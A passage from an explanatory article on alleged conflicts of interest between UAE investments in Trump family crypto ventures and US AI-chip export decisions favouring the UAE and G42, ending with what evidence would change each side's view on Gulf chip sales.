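In a second deal that May, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon heads, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid with USD1, a digital coin that World Liberty issues and backs with dollars. World Liberty can invest those dollars and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, by Bloomberg's estimate.

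The senators' report, which IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) dates to June 2026, lists ten decisions that helped the UAE, all made since the first deal. They include the repeal of Biden's chip caps, the preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year and the approval of 35,000 for G42. The senators say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. After the July rule, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

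The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Jacob Helberg told Congress that the US wants to export AI chips anyway.

Public evidence shows that the payments and the decisions happened, but not that the payments caused the decisions. Several of the ten decisions have other plausible explanations. The repeal of the chip caps applied worldwide, and Nvidia had its own reasons to want it. G42 also waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for its first large approval, which covered about a third of the annual number of chips in the preliminary agreement. That delay is a reason to doubt that the sheikh was paying for chips. The July rule is harder to explain without the payments, because the US gave up a lot and seems to have received little in return.

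The stake makes American threats less believable to the Emiratis, even if no official ever did the UAE a favor because of the money. Blacklisting G42 would punish a company whose chief executive joined the board of the president's family business, and whose controlling shareholder was the family's largest known outside partner in that business.

The dispute is likely to grow. International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the stake in late November. Just Security's article had predicted tougher political scrutiny if Congress changed hands in that month's elections. Democrats won, so they will be able to demand documents from the Commerce Department before G42's exemption expires in April. Outsiders could learn far more from records of who asked for the July rule, and whether security officials objected,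 than from the timing of the payments.

### What would change each side's mind

The case for binding Gulf partners depends on their having something to lose. Its supporters should reconsider if US officials catch a Gulf operator serving a banned Chinese customer and keep allowing chip shipments, because that would show the operator had nothing to lose. They should also worry if BIS renews G42's exemption in April 2027 without an American takeover or any published conditions.

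Those who want to shut the Gulf out should reconsider if Huawei delivered about 50,000 of its newer chips to a Gulf buyer while Chinese companies were still short of them. A sale that large would mean that Beijing was willing to leave its own companies short to win the region, while a sale of 2,000 would prove little. The fear of diversion would also be harder to sustain if American inspectors could visit the campuses unannounced, published their results and found nothing wrong for two or three years, though the objection to building so much AI capacity abroad would remain.

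The middle position, selling in stages, would be hard to defend if Gulf buyers refused firm conditions and did well without American chips, or if Washington proved unable to hold back a shipment. In the second case, staged sales would in practice differ from unrestricted sales only in their paperwork, so anyone who considers unrestricted sales too dangerous would have to favor selling nothing.
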